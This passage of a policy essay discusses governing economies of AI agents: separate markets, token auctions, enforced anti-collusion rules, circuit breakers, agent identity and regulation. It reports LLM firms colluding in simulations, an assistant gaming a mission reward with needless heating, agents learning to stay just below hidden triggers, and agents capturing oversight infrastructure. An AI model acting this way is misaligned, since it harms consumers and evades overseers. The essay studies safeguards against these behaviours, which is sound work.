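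Remedies get harder to apply further down the table. The town could limit each party to one reservation because everybody booked through the same site. If assistants phoned the restaurants directly, each restaurant would see one ordinary booking, and nobody could enforce the limit.

### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest deliberately building shared markets for agents. They call a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a large and very permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. In practice, agents would then be taking part in the existing human economy.

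One way to insulate the two economies from each other is to give agents their own currency. Suppose assistants trade in tokens and can together convert no more than £1 million worth of them into pounds each day. If they all rush to convert £50 million, it takes 50 days, which gives people time to find out what went wrong. The same limit would also delay users who need the money for ordinary expenses such as rent.

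Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but any channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "leakage problem". It suggests that agents should reach outside data only through approved connections, and that a person should check payments, messages and code before they take effect.

If 35 million users each had an agent that took ten actions a week, and one action in 100 needed two minutes of an independent reviewer's time, the reviews would occupy about 2,900 people full time. Tomašev and colleagues themselves doubt that human checks would cope with very large volumes.

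They designed these measures mainly for a more extreme danger than crowded restaurants. They worry that many limited agents could, without anybody noticing, together amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Strict insulation makes more sense as a protection against AGI than against triple bookings. They acknowledge that many of the measures don't yet fully exist.

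No developer can insulate the agent economy alone, because the developer's users could switch to an assistant with fewer restrictions. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore recommends supervised pilots with a specific task, such as running a university campus's energy grid or distributing water in a farming district. Each pilot would have one operator and a measurable result, but it would reveal less about assistants whose users want different things.

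### Equal tokens and common missions

A separate currency could also reduce the advantage of being rich. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everybody starts with the same number of tokens and bids for what they want.

Dworkin's test of a fair division is that nobody prefers somebody else's share to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 tokens a month, and both want the last free table at a restaurant. It is Ana's anniversary, so her assistant bids 60 tokens, while Ben's bids 30. Ana gets the table and has 40 tokens left. Ben still has his 100 tokens, and would rather have those than the table and 40 tokens.

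A better assistant might guess that Ben will stop at 30 and bid 31 for Ana, leaving her with 69 tokens. The site can remove that advantage by charging the winner the second-highest bid, so Ana would pay Ben's 30 however much more she offered. But her assistant still has to judge what the table is worth compared with everything else she may want that month. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may bid better, so equal tokens would reduce the inequality between users but not remove it. People who have no assistant, or don't want one to bid for them, would need another arrangement.

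The evidence for such auctions is thin. Tomašev and colleagues cite a few early studies with promising results, but those results depended on agents that could foresee what they would lose by giving way.

Tokens could reward assistants for work towards a public goal, an arrangement called a "mission economy" after the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on missions. A city might pay assistants a token for every unit of electricity they move from the evening to the night. This could solve a collective action problem, since each household would gain by helping. But an assistant might schedule unnecessary heating for the evening so that it can earn tokens by moving it to the night.

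Before anyone applied mission policies to agents, Kirchherr and colleagues argued in 2023 that these policies take a contested goal for granted, rely too much on control from above, involve too narrow a range of people, pick winners in advance and neglect side effects. Tomašev and colleagues think agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because agents' incentives can be written into the system. That might help a city reach its goal, but wouldn't help residents decide what the goal should be.

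### Published penalties for collusion

The evidence for enforced rules is better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues introduced a "governance graph" to stop their simulated firms from dividing a market among themselves. This public file listed each status a firm could have, what would move it to another status and what penalty would follow.

Every firm started in good standing. A simple detection program, which used no language model, looked for signs such as one firm dominating a product. The system first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort suspended it from producing for several rounds. A firm that improved for two rounds earned a credit towards a lower fine. The system notified firms of their status each round but never altered the quantities they chose.

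| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Collusion fell in all six pairings of models. With the written ban, it rose in the pairing of two GPT-5 Mini firms.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

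where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty and S is the expected size of the penalty. In the earlier headphones example, each shop earned an extra £100 a day by keeping its price at £60. If the chance of a penalty each day is one in five, the penalty has to be at least £500. A written ban sets S at zero, so it fails the test however firmly somebody words it, unless the agents obey for other reasons.

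Announcing the penalties wasn't enough either. The system had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

The experiment's main weakness is that it measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, two of the things the detector penalised. The firms may have learned to keep those numbers down without competing much harder. Their profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests a real change, but the fines account for part of the fall. Both measures would also miss collusion between the two headphone shops, since they sell the same product in equal amounts. The experiment had only two firms in each market, and the enforcer could see everything they produced. A booking site or an online marketplace could copy this arrangement, but nobody could collect the fines on the open web.

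### Slowing assistants down

Limits on how fast assistants can act are meant to stop runaway reactions. Reid and colleagues describe an energy market in which one supplier cuts its price slightly and a huge number of assistants switch to it. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all switch to the next supplier.

For example, suppose two power suppliers serve 1,000 households. Each supplier charges each household £100 a month plus 10p for every customer it has, because extra power costs it more. If everyone is with the first supplier, it charges £200 and the second charges £100. Every assistant switches its household to the second supplier, the prices swap, and the next month they all switch back.

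Now suppose only a tenth of a supplier's customers are allowed to leave each month. After seven months the households are split almost evenly, and from then on the two prices stay within about £6 of each other. In the first month, however, 900 households that want to leave the expensive supplier have to stay. A regulator could impose this limit, but no single assistant's deployer would, because its own users would have to wait.

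Reid and colleagues also suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction. If every household in the example waited the same extra month, they would all still switch at once, but less often. A delay helps if somebody uses the time to intervene. It also lets users correct mistakes, such as a purchase their agent decided on after they had lowered its spending limit.

A circuit breaker acts only when something seems wrong. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels of response, from higher charges or a speed limit for the agents involved to a pause on all non-essential activity. Stock exchanges already use similar breakers. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20 per cent.

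Circuit breakers can also make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the limit stopped them. Assistants that knew about a limit could rush to act before it much faster than those investors did.

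Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact triggers and keep changing them, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead published their rules, so that firms could see the penalties for misconduct and outsiders could check the enforcement. Neither paper tests secret rules against public ones. A compromise would be to publish the penalties but keep some detection thresholds secret, as tax authorities do when they choose whom to audit.

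Small fees could discourage excessive activity before a breaker is needed. At 1p a message, someone who sends 50 messages would pay 50p, while an assistant that sends 100,000 would pay £1,000. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents more for adding information that a shared database already contains. On the boiler forum, that would discourage thousands of copies of the same answer, but it would also discourage the five people who independently confirm that a repair works. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful.

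### Knowing whose assistant it is

A limit of one reservation per party works only if the booking site can tell when three assistants belong to the same party. Pretending to be several people is called a Sybil attack, and it undermines any system that counts users or gives each one an equal share. According to Reid and colleagues, researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person.

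*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that every agent in a market carry an identifier that nobody can forge, linked to a verified legal owner. If an agent created other agents, they would be traceable to the same owner. OpenAI's 2023 paper proposed identifiers mainly so that somebody could be held responsible for an accident. In the restaurant town, the site could also use them to count how many parties were triple-booking.

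Payment companies have begun to do something similar. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets the shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. Outside payment networks, coverage is patchy. A company can identify the agents on its own platform, but nobody issues identifiers for agents that people run on their own computers, and companies have little reason to start.

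Identification also reduces privacy, since a record of everything a person's assistants do could reveal an illness or a debt. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that reveal one fact and nothing else. A buyer's assistant could prove that it can afford a bicycle without showing the seller its budget. Proving that each account belongs to a different person is harder. Some systems scan people's irises, and others rely on verified people to vouch for one another. These systems could shut out people who refuse the scan or know nobody in the network.

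### Shared warnings and spare capacity

If one lender discovers that its model rejects good applicants with foreign addresses, four other lenders using the same model can check for the fault only if they hear about it. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing a market should have to report incidents to one another. But a company may not want to disclose its mistakes. An attacker could also use a detailed report to repeat the failure, so Tomašev and colleagues would let only vetted people see the reports.

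Aviation's system for reporting safety problems is a somewhat encouraging precedent. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who sent them. But such reporting depends on people knowing that something has gone wrong, as pilots usually do, and a rejected applicant may not know.

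Correlated failures also call for spare capacity. When there were two model providers, each with room for 25 per cent more traffic, one could not cover for the other. With n providers of equal size, each needs room for an extra 1/(n − 1) of its normal traffic to cover for one that fails. That is 100 per cent with two providers but 25 per cent with five. If each provider had 25 per cent spare capacity, competition policy that kept five in business would therefore make the service more reliable than having only two. This assumes that customers' systems work with all five and that the providers don't fail together.

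### A basic assistant, and a way to do without one

A government could give everyone a basic assistant, or require companies to offer one cheaply. European Union law sets a precedent in banking by giving legal residents a right to a basic payment account. At £20 a month, assistants for a million people would cost £240 million a year. A basic assistant would help more with tasks such as checking a tax bill than with competing for a flat.

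A public assistant would need protection from the government that paid for it. Someone challenging a benefits decision has reason to worry if the office that made the decision also chose the assistant's instructions. Vouchers that people could spend on any approved assistant would reduce that risk, though they would then have to choose between assistants whose quality they couldn't easily judge.

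A right to deal with an institution without an assistant would protect people whom assistants serve badly, as well as those who don't want one. The council described earlier closed its £200,000 telephone line because only 5,000 callers still used it, at £40 a call. Keeping the line open would cost no more than it did before assistants arrived, and still only £4 for each of the 50,000 requests the council receives, including those that now come through the website. But the council would give up a saving, and taxpayers might reasonably ask whether £200,000 could help those 5,000 people more in another way.

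A right to avoid assistants also needs a standard of service. If the website replies in a minute and the telephone line takes three weeks, people have that right only in theory. European data protection law already gives people some rights to human involvement when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. It doesn't guarantee a telephone line, or protect people who are left waiting for a human official because assistants have filled the queue.

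### What official documents ask for

In the Australian report, Reid and colleagues go through the failures tier by tier and list who could act on each. They make no policy recommendations, and the report's publication doesn't commit the government to anything. They identify a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company can see all its own agents but not the wider pattern they belong to. They suggest joint testing and shared monitoring where organisations have agreed on common rules, and conclude that the infrastructure missing from open environments needs funding and coordination that no single organisation can supply.

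They assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so they don't directly analyse two private users' assistants, like Rita's and Robert's. They also concentrate on failures between agents, which leaves out most of the burden on courts and complaints offices.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for research, such as gradual field tests, rather than rules. The 2025 edition already treated monitoring the wider AI ecosystem as a separate research area from monitoring a single system. That is the right distinction for aggregate effects, but a research agenda doesn't oblige companies to share their data.

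The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under its safety chapter, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other "systemic" risks, considering examples such as harm to democratic processes, economic security and the environment.

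Many aggregate effects could still fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition requires that a risk can spread at scale, which fits these effects well, but also that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An older model can write a court complaint or book three tables, so a provider could argue that longer queues don't count, though an effect on elections would be harder to dismiss. The Code treats a model's tendency to collude or clash with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. But each provider assesses its own models, so three providers could each find a small effect without anyone having to add them up.

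The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is narrower. Under it, OpenAI tracks a kind of harm only if it is severe and either sudden or impossible to remedy, among other requirements. These criteria fit a cyberattack, but a public forum that shrinks over five years would probably not qualify.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some people think existing law can deal with most of this. Competition authorities handle price-fixing, and financial regulators already require circuit breakers. European consumer law bans undisclosed paid placement in search results, and it would be odd to exempt a shopping assistant because it recommends products in conversation. New rules might also be premature. Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found that few were deliberately building systems in which agents coordinate, and that customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks. A law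 written for that market could soon be out of date.

Tacit collusion is the clearest example of a gap in the law. In the United States and the European Union, competition law generally requires evidence that companies agreed or coordinated. Two pricing programs that independently learn to charge £60 may leave no such evidence. The gap is narrower in Britain, where the competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes even if no company has broken the law. A country might therefore need to extend an existing power rather than create a new regulator.

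Another objection is that central systems concentrate power. The operator of the agent register can exclude a rival's agents, and anyone who controls the circuit breaker can stop the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the infrastructure their own paper proposes and use it as a weapon. High compliance costs could also leave only large developers able to take part, which would make correlated failures more likely.

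The opposing argument is that each existing body sees too little. Imagine that a fault in a popular model adds 2 per cent to the complaints at each of 20 public offices. If each office's monthly total normally varies by about 3 per cent, none of them will notice. But if those variations are independent, the average across all 20 normally varies by only 3/√20, or about 0.7 per cent, so a 2 per cent rise would stand out.

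To find that rise, someone has to collect 20 monthly totals, but they don't need a register of every assistant or the power to switch assistants off. The case for pooled monitoring is therefore much stronger than the case for central control, and people who oppose central control could accept pooled monitoring. People would still disagree about what to do when monitoring finds something, particularly if the harm spreads faster than a court or a parliament can act.

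### Questions to add to a checklist

A deployer can't measure the total effect of everybody's assistants, but it can describe its own contribution and make the total easier for others to work out. These questions would fit into a checklist like OpenAI's:

- How much does the assistant request for each user, and how much of that does it later cancel? The restaurant assistant's deployer would answer "three tables" and "two".
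- How does it behave alongside many copies of itself, and alongside other companies' assistants? Reid and colleagues suggest building a range of plausible counterparts when the real ones aren't available for testing.
- Can the businesses and offices it contacts tell that it is an assistant, and tell when several belong to the same user?
- Which model and services does it depend on, and would the backup still work if every other customer needed it on the same day?
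- How can somebody who isn't a user report a harm, and who will read the report?
- What would make the deployer slow the assistant down? A booking assistant's deployer could agree with restaurants on a maximum rate of cancellations.
- When will the deployer repeat the tests? Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes when it has a handful of competitors and faces dozens six months later.

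Most of these answers would be more useful to a booking site or a regulator than to the deployer, so the checklist would also need to include who receives them.
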